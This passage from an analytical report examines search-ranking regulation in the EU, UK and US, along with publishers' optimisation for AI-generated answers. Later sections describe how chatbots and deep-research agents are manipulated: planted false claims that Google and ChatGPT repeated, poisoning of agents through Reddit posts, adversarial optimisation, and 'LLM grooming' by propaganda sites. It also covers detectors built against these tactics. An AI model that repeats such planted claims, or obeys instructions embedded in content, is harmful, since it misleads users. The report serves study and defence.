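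This reading of "distinct" is very wide. Few people who play solitaire on a results page would say they had entered another market. Operators may worry that any useful box will now count as a separate service, but the article allows such boxes as long as they don't get a prominence that similar services cannot have. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google placed its own services at the top or gave them better visuals and filters, without doing the same for rivals. It now has to treat rivals' services fairly compared with its own. The search fine came to 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but if Google did not comply within 60 days, it risked periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

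### What Google has changed since

Google responded that the decision would make search worse. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Walker wrote for the company that it was having to remove features such as instant prices for hotels and flights. PPC Land (2026) contrasts this with the 2025 response of Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer, to a similar claim. Höppner said that the Act never requires Google to remove direct links to hotels and that Google had chosen to comply that way. The decision supports Höppner on this narrow point, since it orders equal treatment but not the removal of any feature.

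PPC Land also reports figures from both sides. In a survey of 5,000 European consumers that Google cited, 60% said they had to search for longer than before the Act. Mirai, a company that sells technology to hotels, found that hotels in the countries covered by the Act received 30% fewer clicks and 36% fewer direct bookings than hotels elsewhere. These figures reflect the changes Google chose to make, so they cannot show whether another way of complying would have done less damage. The hotel figures do suggest that equal treatment can hurt hotels, because a box that links straight to hotels competes with comparison sites, and giving those sites more room can leave less for the hotels themselves.

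One alternative is to keep the boxes and include rivals in them. In February, Republic World (2026) described a planned layout that would show the highest-ranked specialised search services by default, with hotels and airlines listed above or below them. By early September, Google had changed its European travel results and was saying that their quality had fallen sharply, according to Ars Technica's *Google complies with EU rules for travel searches* (2026). In July, the Commission had called Google's proposed changes to free shopping, hotel and flight results substantial progress, but it was still assessing those for shopping advertisements and sports. Industry groups welcomed the decision the day it came out but were less confident about what would follow. The *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published by the European railway association CER, described practical compliance as unresolved.

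Google said in July that it was considering an appeal, which would not suspend its duty to comply. Its September appeal concerns different orders, on sharing search data and opening up Android (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

The decision makes no finding about AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has proposed how it would apply the same principles to them, and the Commission has left the matter to further talks. If AI Mode let people compare hotel prices and book a room, it would closely resemble the hotel box. A paragraph that summarises pages from Google's general index is harder to classify, because the index is open in principle to every website. An answer could still fall under the Act without a list of results, because the Act's definition of ranking includes cases where a service presents only one result. Defining equal treatment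 is a harder problem. On a results page, the Commission can compare positions, pictures and filters. If a generated paragraph recommends Google Flights, it is unclear whether a rival should get a mention, a link or an equally favourable description.

### The British rule, clause by clause

British regulators have included generated answers from the start. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on it. On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed a rule on fair ranking, set out in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*.

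The rule covers the ranking and presentation of organic results that people in the UK see, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also covers the position of organic results relative to Google's boxes and generated answers. It does not cover paid results, their placement or the space they take up, so Google could follow the rule and still fill the top of the page with advertisements. The consumer group Which? (2026) had asked for fair ranking across the whole page. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the rule, records similar requests from businesses, some of which said that paid and organic content were becoming harder to tell apart. The CMA replied that it had seen no new evidence or argument to justify a wider scope. By contrast, the European Commission's decision covers Google's paid shopping box as well as its free one.

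Google must rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. In doing so, it may not consider whether a publisher:

- advertises on Google;
- has other commercial or contractual arrangements with Google;
- has kept its content out of Google's generated answers or out of Google services other than search;
- has exercised contractual or statutory rights against Google.

The third item is relevant to Grossman and colleagues' finding that sites blocking Google-Extended appeared less often as sources in AI Overviews. That was only a correlation, but the CMA expects Google to be able to show that it complies, so a British publisher with the same experience would have grounds to ask for an explanation.

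Google must also apply the same objective criteria to its own products as to equivalent products from others. In its public response to the consultation, Google said that it already did so and that it gave its own products no special treatment (Google, 2026). However, the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* explain that Google may design its flights box to include only Google's own inputs. The CMA will look at how high Google places the box, but not at what is in it or how attractive it is. In the EU decision, better visuals and filters were part of the breach, so a flights box that is lawful in the UK could still be unlawful in the EU.

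Google may depart from the equal-criteria clause for up to six months after introducing a new feature, to the extent strictly necessary to test it, because nobody knows how useful a feature is until people have used it. Google wanted this exemption to cover improvements to existing features too, and wanted to be able to extend it just by notifying the CMA. The CMA insisted on approving any extension. The barred considerations remain barred during the six months. Still, each new feature starts its own period, and half a year at the top of the page is enough time for people to get used to a service.

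Google has to tell publishers how it ranks and warn them of "material changes". It must give at least 30 business days' notice if publishers could do something specific to avoid or reduce the effect, as with its policy against sites that hijack the browser's back button. It must give at least 15 business days' notice if publishers could do nothing specific, but the change may shift rankings significantly and Google can explain it. The CMA's example of this second kind is BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2019 to help interpret queries. So Google does not have to give notice of a large change if publishers cannot act on it and Google cannot explain it. Such changes could become more common as Google uses machine learning for more of its ranking.

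Publishers can send Google feedback if a material change harms the working of a UK market in a way that the change's stated purpose does not account for. They cannot use this channel only to complain that a competitor has overtaken them. If at least 50 publishers send feedback within 30 business days, Google must pass it to the CMA, which can also take up a change on its own initiative. A publisher that Google has manually penalised can ask for reconsideration, and the CMA expects a substantive reply within 14 business days. Publishers that Google has manually removed from its index must also have a way to settle disputes outside Google's own complaints process. Foundem, which blamed Google's software for its fall in 2006, could have used only the feedback channel, and would have needed 49 other publishers to send feedback before Google had to pass it to the CMA.

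The CMA first proposed that an independent auditor examine Google's ranking processes at the outset. Google objected that this was unnecessary, and the CMA settled for an implementation plan from Google, followed by compliance reports every six months in the first year and then annually if no problems arise. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR compliance reporting notice* requires the reports to summarise the publishers' complaints that Google's internal "Honest Results" team has considered. The CMA can still demand documents, commission expert reports and open an investigation.

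### Is "objective" clear enough?

Skyscanner, Trainline and a few others asked the CMA to define "objective". They wanted criteria based on externally verifiable standards and open to outside scrutiny. The CMA replied that the meaning was "sufficiently clear through a plain reading of the term".

The word "objective" is ambiguous. An objective decision may be one that does not depend on who benefits. One test is whether the order would change if two services swapped owners. Google Shopping failed that test because no service except Google's could appear in the box. But an objective criterion may also be one that outsiders can measure and agree on. This is closer to what the respondents wanted, and the CMA's own examples of acceptable criteria (relevance, quality and user context) do not meet it very well. In Voorhees's experiment, for example, the trained assessors agreed on fewer than half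 of the documents that either had called relevant.

Suppose Google scores two hotel services, its own and a rival's, from 0 to 1 on relevance and on how up to date their prices are. The rival's service gets 0.9 for relevance and 0.5 for prices. Google's gets 0.8 for relevance and, because hotels send it their prices directly, 1 for prices.

| Weight on relevance | Weight on fresh prices | Rival | Google's service |
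|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Google applies the same measurable criteria to both services with either set of weights, and swapping their owners would not change the scores. But by choosing the weights, Google can decide which service ranks higher. Whether this is self-preferencing depends on why Google chose them, as with the rule on live prices that moved an operator's own shopping guide up the rankings.

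A definition would not have solved this. If the CMA had limited Google to criteria that anyone can verify, such as price or page speed, Google would have had to ignore much of what makes a page useful. The CMA can also rely on its notes, which require criteria that give people the most relevant and highest-quality results, and it can ask Google for the tests behind its choice of weights. The word's plain meaning is therefore good enough when Google applies one standard to itself and another to its rivals, but it does not help much when Google chooses a single standard that happens to suit it. In those cases, a duty to record why Google chose its weights would be more useful than a definition, and it would produce the kind of evidence that Grimmelmann's adviser theory requires.

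### Openness and gaming

If Google published its ranking weights, companies such as Trainline and Skyscanner could check whether they favor Google's own services, but spammers could also use them to manipulate the results. Suppose a search engine ranks chairs partly by the number of customer reviews, because good chairs tend to attract more reviews. Once sellers know this, some will buy reviews. The number of reviews then becomes a less reliable sign of quality, so the results get worse and honest sellers lose places to dishonest ones.

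For this reason the CMA lets Google withhold information about a material change if disclosing it could lead to the manipulation of search results. When Google changes an important ranking criterion, it has to explain what it is trying to achieve, but not which "proxy signals" it uses to measure this. In the chair example, Google would announce that it wanted to favour products that satisfied their buyers, but would not mention counting reviews.

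The distinction works well for rules about conduct. If Google announces that it will penalise sites that hijack the back button, publishers can escape the penalty only by stopping, which is what Google wants. The same is broadly true of its policy on site reputation abuse, another of the CMA's examples of a change publishers can act on. Publicity does harm mainly when a signal is easier to fake than the quality it stands in for.

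It works less well for detecting discrimination. The CMA wants publishers to receive enough detail to identify possible cases themselves, but a bias in favour of Google's hotel service could lie entirely in a secret signal or its weight. Google also has an incentive to claim that a lot of information would help spammers. If it withholds information on commercial grounds, it has to tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The notes do not clearly require the same when Google withholds information to prevent manipulation, although the CMA could use its general powers to ask. Confidential disclosure to the CMA avoids most of the risk of gaming, but publishers then have to rely on the regulator to find discrimination they cannot detect themselves.

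In an annex to its consultation response, Google (2026) argued in February 2026 that it already gave publishers abundant information about its ranking criteria, free of charge and in plain language. On 24 November it opened the ranking hub that gathers this material. *Google releases new search ranking transparency hub* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the hub's contents as descriptions of Google's ranking systems, timelines for notice, status updates and structured ways to send feedback. These closely match the CMA's requirements. On the same day, Google announced its December update to its core ranking systems before starting to roll it out. The hub opened about three weeks before Google has to comply, on 17 December 2026, according to the CMA's summary for businesses, *Fair ranking conduct requirement*. Publishers cannot use the hub to confirm that Google scores its own services as the documentation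 describes.

### Rankings as opinions in American courts

A similar rule in the United States would face a constitutional objection, because courts there have treated rankings as opinions. In 2002 Google lowered the score of Search King, an Oklahoma company that had begun selling advertising space on highly ranked websites. Search King sued for interference with its business and lost in 2003. The federal court reasoned that the score was Google's opinion of a website's significance, that other search engines rated significance differently, and that nobody could prove such an opinion false. The First Amendment therefore protected the score even if Google had lowered it on purpose. The court did not need to decide whether Google believed the lower score, which would have mattered under Grimmelmann's theory.

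In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a court extended the protection to political choices about which results to show. Eight New Yorkers who wrote in support of democracy in China accused Baidu, the Chinese search engine, of leaving their work out of its American results at the Chinese government's request. The court compared Baidu to a newspaper editor and held that it was free to favour some political ideas over others. It also observed that users could switch to Google or Bing with a click. That argument is weaker when the defendant is Google, which has a much larger share of searches.

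The opinion defence might not protect self-preferencing. Neither of those cases was about an operator using its ranking to take over another market, and the Supreme Court made clear in a 1945 case against the Associated Press that newspapers must obey antitrust law despite their editorial freedom. American complaints have tended to fail on other grounds. The Federal Trade Commission closed its investigation of Google in 2013 after concluding that Google's changes to its search results could plausibly be improvements. In 2023 a federal judge rejected a claim by a group of states that Google had mistreated specialised search services, because the states had not shown harm to competition. The EU removed both defences when it passed the Digital Markets Act.

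In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or rank what people post. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that selecting and arranging other people's speech, as Facebook does in its news feed, is itself expression. A state may not interfere with that expression to produce what the state considers a better balance of views. A law requiring politically balanced search results would probably fail for this reason.

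The majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what users do online, without applying any standards of the company's own. This is awkward for Google, which usually answers accusations of bias by saying that it shows people what they find most relevant. That makes its ranking sound more like the feeds the majority did not address. Google has a stronger claim that its ranking is expressive when it applies its own judgement of quality, as it did when it demoted the page denying the Holocaust. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a case about a Californian law on addictive feeds, a federal appeals court treated the question of whether a feed is expressive as one that depends on how its algorithm works.

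Claiming a ranking as one's own speech can also create legal risk. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court heard the case of a child who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". It held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression under *Moody*, so the protection did not cover them. Courts in other parts of the country do not have to follow the ruling. If they did, a search engine that defended its ranking as an opinion might be liable for harm the ranking caused.

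The law on chatbots is even less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A company could argue that its staff express themselves through the standards they train into a model. That argument would be stronger for a policy on medical advice than for a hidden instruction to recommend the company's own furniture shop. The instruction would be a human choice, but a court might well class the resulting recommendation as commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect when it is misleading.

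## Web pages written to be ranked or quoted

Operators control ranking, but publishers write most of the material and have good reason to shape it. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means writing and arranging pages so that search engines rank them higher. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means doing so to get the pages mentioned or cited in generated answers. Operators encourage some of these practices, such as giving pages descriptive addresses, which helps readers as well as software. They forbid others as spam.

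### What Google counts as spam

In its policies for web search, Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. The definition used to cover only attempts to get content ranked highly, but on 15 May 2026 Google widened it to include attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Schwartz compares the two versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google said the change only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. The addition does not cover a page written only to influence ChatGPT, though such a page may break Google's other rules.

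The definition does not explain "manipulate", so the meaning has to come from the practices Google lists. Its descriptions of them rely mainly on four tests:

| Practice | Concealment | Aim of ranking | Little value | Undisclosed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing search engines different content from users | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Hidden text or links | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Stuffing a page with keywords | – | Yes | – | – |
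| Near-identical pages that funnel visitors elsewhere | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Reusing an expired site's address for its reputation | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Mass-produced, unoriginal pages | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Copying other sites | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Link spam | – | Yes | – | If someone bought the links |
| Outside content placed on a reputable site | – | Yes | – | – |

Some rules don't fit the table. Malware and fake online tools harm or deceive users directly, and hacked content is wrong because the site's owner never agreed to it. Google also counts automated queries as spam because they use up its resources, even if they don't change any rankings.

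Concealment is the easiest test to apply, since Google can compare what its crawler received with what a visitor sees. Google makes exceptions for tabs that open when a user clicks and for text meant for screen readers. Judging a page's value takes more discretion, but people can at least read the page and say whether it adds anything.

Google's rule on paid links protects its rankings more than it protects readers. Google allows these links if the page's code marks them as "sponsored" or "nofollow", a signal that its software should not treat them as recommendations. Readers don't normally see that mark, so a publisher can follow the rule without telling them about the payment.

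### When most commercial pages are written to rank

Every practice in the table is meant to improve a page's ranking, but so is most commercial writing on the web. Suppose ErgoChair pays for a guide to choosing an office chair. It picks the subject because many people search for it, and puts their usual search terms in the title. It would not have paid for the guide if search engines did not exist. If that makes ranking the primary purpose, many useful guides are spam. But if the primary purpose is to sell chairs and ranking is only a means, spammers can say the same, since they also seek rankings to make money.

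Google's rule on mass-produced pages avoids some of this difficulty because it applies only to pages that were not made to help users. The two hundred accurate pages that ErgoChair's specialist firm published might not break the rule if each one answers a question shoppers have. Google's separate rule against making a page for every variation of a query seems stricter.

A more workable test would be whether each feature of a page would still be worth including if ranking software ignored it. A clear title and a table of seat heights would pass, because shoppers use them. Hidden text would fail, because shoppers can't see it. The two hundred pages would probably fail too, because a shopper needs only one or two of them and the rest exist to match different wordings. This test explains most of Google's list without requiring anyone to guess a publisher's intent, but it leaves borderline cases,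 such as a useful paragraph that repeats a search phrase more often than necessary.

Google has the same reason to keep its rule vague as to keep its ranking signals secret, and it reserves the right to act against practices it has not listed. Publishers therefore cannot always tell in advance what is allowed. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that nobody outside Google knows where it draws the line between earning a mention in an answer and engineering one. Site owners often cannot see whether an answer mentioned them, so they may not notice a penalty.

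Enforcement is also hard to observe. Google completed its March 2026 spam update in 19.5 hours without saying what it targeted, according to PPC Land. The June update was the first since the new wording, but Google did not say whether it would deal with manipulated answers through such updates, its existing automated system or human reviewers.

### What optimisation for generated answers achieves

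Aggarwal and colleagues gave GEO its name in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, which they presented at a conference in 2024. They rewrote web pages in nine ways and measured how much of a generated answer then relied on each page. One of their measures adds up the words in the sentences that cite a page, giving more weight to sentences near the start:

Visibility = sum over sentences citing the page of (number of words × weight for position) ÷ total words in the answer

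Adding citations, quotations or statistics to a page raised its visibility by up to about 40%. This gain is relative, so a page with 10 points of visibility could rise to about 14. Repeating keywords, an old SEO technique, did not help.

The 40% figure applies to pages that the model has already received. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same nine kinds of rewriting would help a product win a ranking. For each of 480 shopping queries, a language model ranked about ten listings. The chosen product reached the top three for 7.1% of queries before rewriting and for between 7% and 9% afterwards, depending on the method. A larger share of an answer therefore does not necessarily mean a better chance of being recommended. The test used one small model, GPT-4o mini, and a single rewrite per listing, so a more persistent seller might do better.

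Besides rewriting their clients' pages, commercial firms use language models to write material for many likely questions, place it on outside sites such as Reddit, and track which answers mention the client, according to Wen and colleagues. Wen's team had to rely on the firms' own websites and blogs for this description. Academic experiments miss much of what these firms sell because they mostly alter one page in a fixed collection and assume that the system will retrieve it.

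### The same goal under different constraints

Wen and colleagues consider optimisation honest if its claims are true and checkable. They argue that dishonest optimisers also want as much exposure as possible, but are willing to use invented statistics, fake endorsements and instructions addressed to the model to get it. A publisher can therefore try hard to be quoted without doing anything dishonest.

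The argument also implies that dishonest sellers have an advantage, because they can do everything an honest seller can and more. Unless cheating has a downside, their best campaign will get at least as much exposure as the best honest one. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, found a related problem in experiments with fictitious products on Bing and Perplexity. Each seller could gain by manipulating the answers, no matter how many others already did, but when several did, they were all worse off than if none had. Honest sellers therefore benefit from penalties for cheating, as long as the penalties fall on the sellers who cheat.

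Accurate but one-sided promotion is harder to classify as manipulation or legitimate influence. Suppose ErgoChair publishes a table comparing its chair with four rivals on weight and adjustability. It leaves out price and length of guarantee, on which all four rivals do better. Every figure is correct and links to the manufacturer's specifications, but a chatbot that relies on the table may still recommend the chair to someone who mainly wants a long guarantee.

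Sellers do not normally have to advertise their rivals' strengths, so the table on ErgoChair's own site can be ordinary advertising, and a shopper who reads it there can allow for its bias. This is harder when the chatbot repeats the comparison as its own advice, so the same table can be misleading in an answer.

Requiring every page to include all the facts that might affect a choice would be impractical, because shoppers care about different facts. A narrower rule would bar ErgoChair from presenting the table as a complete comparison or using it to claim that its chair is the best overall. The operator also bears some responsibility. It can name ErgoChair as the source and look up prices and guarantees elsewhere.

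Wen's team accepts that commercial optimisation often uses accurate content, and that filters against falsehoods would not stop it. They want chatbots to disclose when the sources behind an answer have a commercial interest in it. Disclosure would give the shopper a reason to be cautious, but it would not supply the missing guarantee.

### How easily planted claims reach an answer

Early in 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. It ranked him first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claims within 24 hours. He also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI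 Overview described two of them.

Hardly anyone else had written about these subjects, so the systems had little to compare Germain's pages with. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article claiming a later victory, a chatbot kept naming Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his BBC report and other coverage had strengthened his claim, even though the report said it was false. These two stunts suggest that the first person to write about a subject has a large advantage, though they cannot show how often planted claims succeed. Shopping queries usually have more competition, but Germain reported finding answers about health and personal finance that relied on promotional pages, including one that used a company's fake study of a medical product.

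Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), at Cornell, ran a more systematic test in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. The same pages often turned up for differently worded questions.

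The researchers then added a recommendation of about 13 words for something that did not exist, such as a fictional restaurant. They simulated this by altering what the agents received, so nothing appeared on the live web. When an agent retrieved the altered page, its report mentioned the invented name 38% to 51% of the time. News coverage often gave those figures, but the rate across all runs, including those where the agent did not retrieve the page, was 22% to 37%.

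How often the agents named a fictional product varied widely by subject. In reports that drew on an altered page, the two most susceptible agents named a fictional roadside assistance service 67% and 100% of the time, but a fictional cryptocurrency only 30% and 0%. In a separate test with 460 questions about little-studied supplements, one agent recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

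These rates may overstate the danger to ordinary users. The researchers chose subjects where forum advice was likely to matter and altered the pages that each agent retrieved most often. All three agents wrote with GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model. The researchers did not test commercial products this way because that would have meant posting false claims online. For those products, they could only count citations to public posts, which made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. On the other hand, the simulation put the planted text at the end of each page or snippet, where it was least likely to be used.

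Volunteer moderators have to deal with real attempts at manipulation. One told 404 Media about a Reddit thread in which someone asked for advice on cholesterol and later added a link to an app (*It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*). The moderator believes the app's makers staged the conversation. Zhang points out that a planted restaurant tip looks like any other tip, so moderators can hardly ban it for its wording. Reddit replied that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and would ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them.

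Operators could ignore public posts. When Zhang's team tried this with one agent, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider excluding the posts a real loss, because their scores may not capture the value of first-hand experience. They are probably right about advice on cancelling a broadband contract, for which other customers are a good source, but their figures do not show it. Filtering out unnatural language failed because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. The researchers also worked out the cost of having a language model screen every passage, but did not report how well that would work.

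### Detecting optimised text

Yu's team tried this kind of screening on product listings and web passages. Its system, SCI-Defense, uses a language model to score each text from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons that disparage rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. In practice, the system flags a text when it uses at least one device heavily. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking, and the operator can tell the seller which device triggered the flag.

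The researchers tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 texts that software had repeatedly revised to rank higher. Without a defence, these texts put their product or page in the top three 57% of the time, compared with 17% for the originals. SCI-Defense detected 90% of those written as step-by-step reasoning and 96% of those written as reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On web passages, where arguments sound less like a sales pitch, detection fell to 50% for reasoning and 77% for reviews.

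Even a low rate of false alarms matters in a large catalogue. At these rates, if 1% of 100,000 listings were manipulated, the system would catch about 930 manipulated listings and demote about 1,190 honest ones. Sellers would need a way to appeal, which is one reason the researchers record the grounds for each flag.

SCI-Defense does not check whether claims are true, so it may miss a seller who lies in a dry, factual style and flag an honest one who argues enthusiastically. It caught 70% of texts with invented expert quotations but only 3% of those with added statistics and 2% of those rewritten in a more confident tone. The attacks, ranking and detection all used the same model, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. TopCited.ai, which the paper lists among its authors' affiliations, uses the system commercially.

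In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built a detector for optimisation itself. They assembled 3,200 texts, some optimised and some not, and trained the detector on matched pairs. It learned to raise its score when someone had optimised a page and to leave it unchanged when AI had only corrected the grammar. Its F1 score, which combines the share of optimised pages it finds with the share of its flags that are right, was 0.944 out of 1.

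The researchers then ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for real users' queries, and it flagged 8.9% of them. It flagged 7.0% of the pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% of those last modified in 2026, which suggests that GEO is spreading quickly.

That conclusion needs some caution. The paper's error rates imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of the unoptimised test pages, including roughly 12% of those written by AI and under 1% of the rest. If its error rates were the same on the live web, nearly half of its flags would be false alarms. Some of the rise since 2024 could also reflect an increase in unoptimised AI writing. Chu's team calls its figures estimates because outsiders can't be sure why a company wrote a page. Even a correct flag would not show that a page was false or harmful, because the detector looks for optimisation, which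 honest and dishonest publishers both use.

### Lists in which the publisher comes first

Many companies publish articles with titles like "The ten best accounting programs" and put their own product first. A study cited in *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) found that lists of all kinds made up 43.8% of 26,283 sources in ChatGPT's answers. Germain gave a figure of about 44% for lists in which companies rank themselves first. If he was referring to the same study, he overstated the problem, because the 43.8% also includes independent lists.

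A company that publishes a list ranking itself may be sincere, and readers who notice who published the list can discount the ranking. But a chatbot may repeat the ranking without mentioning the company's interest. In January 2026, according to research that Indig summarises, Google began demoting sites that relied on such lists, and several software companies lost 29% to 49% of their visibility in ordinary search within weeks. ChatGPT cited 30% fewer lists in January than in December.

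For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Lily Ray collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 queries about business products on three dates between April and June. When the AI Overviews cited a company's self-ranking list, they left that company out of their recommendations about 69% of the time, according to Search Engine Journal. They tended to recommend established market leaders instead. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October the omission rate had reached 83% and AI Overviews were citing such lists 38% less.

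Ray concludes that a company that calls itself the best may be helping its rivals, since a generated answer can use the company's list as a source on them. That is possible, but the figures do not show that the lists backfire. Chatbots favour well-known brands anyway, so a small company might have been left out just as often if it had published nothing. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without such lists. Ray also works with companies that Google has penalised, as Rijo points out, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

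Lists are still common in ordinary search. Indig examined 60,000 Google queries in August 2026, and PPC Land reports that lists appeared in 55.1% of top-ten results. Sellers' own lists had gained 38% in median traffic since January. Google may have demoted the worst offenders and left most lists alone, or it may treat lists differently in rankings and in answers. In October, Google's John Mueller advised against such tactics because Google's systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). In November, Google also told marketing chiefs to stop producing "top 10" lists (Southern, 2026, *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*).

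### Does the Pravda network groom chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The project suggested that the real audience might be language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The articles could affect a model through its training data or when a chatbot searches the web.

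NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Some answers cited Pravda sites directly. But NewsGuard worded each question in three ways, and only one was neutral. Another assumed that the claim was true, and the third imitated someone trying to produce disinformation. The result therefore helps show how chatbots respond to pressure, but not how often ordinary users encounter the claims.

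Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, most of them with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. The references appeared mainly when the question concerned an obscure claim that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers attribute them to these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, and found little evidence of grooming. However, their study was small and could not rule out effects on other subjects or in other languages.

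A larger study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in October 2025 helps explain the difference. The institute asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, a broader category than the Pravda network. The share was roughly a tenth for neutral questions and a quarter for questions that asked for material to support a pro-Russian claim. A user who asks for evidence of a false story may get a propaganda site because few other sites support the story.

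The two explanations are compatible. Germain's hot-dog article also filled a gap, and he wrote it to change the answers. If the Pravda network publishes obscure claims because it expects chatbots to find nothing else, it is manipulating them through data voids. The studies measure what chatbots repeat and cite, so they cannot establish the network's motive, but they can help in choosing a remedy. If the volume of articles were distorting models on well-covered subjects, developers would need to clean their training data. If the problem is mostly gaps in coverage, a chatbot could say that it has found no reliable source, and news organisations could publish corrections for it to find.

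### Borrowing another site's reputation

A publisher can also make a page more prominent by placing it on a site that already ranks well. In 2024 Google introduced a policy against this practice, which it then called site reputation abuse. The policy forbids publishing outside content on a host site mainly to benefit from the ranking signals the host has earned with its own work. One of Google's examples is a medical site that carries an advertising page about the best casinos. Even if the page is accurate, it ranks higher than it would elsewhere because of the site's reputation for medicine.

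Hosting outside content does not by itself break the rule. Google allows syndicated news, opinion columns and forums, as well as advertising features meant for the site's own readers. Its reviewers look at whether the content matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether copies appear elsewhere. Google says it would probably leave alone a newspaper's voucher section reachable from the home page if the newspaper openly takes editorial responsibility for it. It would probably act against an unsigned article about cannabis oil on a business site if none of the site's menus link to the article. These criteria are more lenient toward publishers than Google's position in November 2024, when it said that a host's involvement or oversight would not excuse the practice.

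News publishers complained that the policy threatened a legitimate source of income. Many run voucher or product-review sections with commercial partners, and the money helps pay for journalism. They also objected that Google was deciding which of their business arrangements were acceptable while competing with them for advertising. Google replied that the policy protects users from low-quality pages and stops companies from paying their way up the rankings. Smaller voucher sites could also object to these arrangements, since they compete without a famous newspaper's reputation.

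In November 2025 the European Commission opened a Digital Markets Act investigation into the policy. It was concerned that Google was demoting news publishers' pages for carrying commercial partners' content. The Commission was examining whether Google gave publishers the fair and non-discriminatory access to its search results that the Act requires in addition to its ban on self-preferencing.

On 30 August 2026 Google stopped applying the policy's penalties to results shown to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The exemption depends on the searcher's location rather than the publisher's, so Google can still penalize a French newspaper's voucher page in results shown in New York or London. Google says that a penalty elsewhere does not affect how it ranks the page for users in the area.

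Such a page may still fall in the rankings for European users. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, but in Europe it can now treat the section as separate from its host and rank it on its own merits. The casino page then competes with other casino pages without help from the medical site. This removes the benefit of the borrowed reputation, whereas a penalty can push a page below where its own quality would place it. Whether the European approach is fairer to a newspaper depends on whether Google separates only the sections that the newspaper has little to do with. Publishers who disagree with a decision can ask for reconsideration and, if eligible, go to mediation.

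## Paid placement and disclosure

Sellers can pay the operator of a search engine or chatbot for placement instead of waiting for it to pick up their pages. Most people accept this if the operator labels the placement as an advertisement, because readers then know the message comes from the seller and can discount it.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that a chair is good. An independent reviewer praises 80% of good chairs and 20% of bad ones, so a favourable review should raise her estimate to 80%. The manufacturer praises its chair either way, so its praise should leave her estimate at 50%. If Ana mistakes the manufacturer's praise for an independent review, she will wrongly raise her estimate to 80%. Labelling the praise as advertising prevents that mistake, and she can still use any facts in the advertisement that she can check, such as the price.

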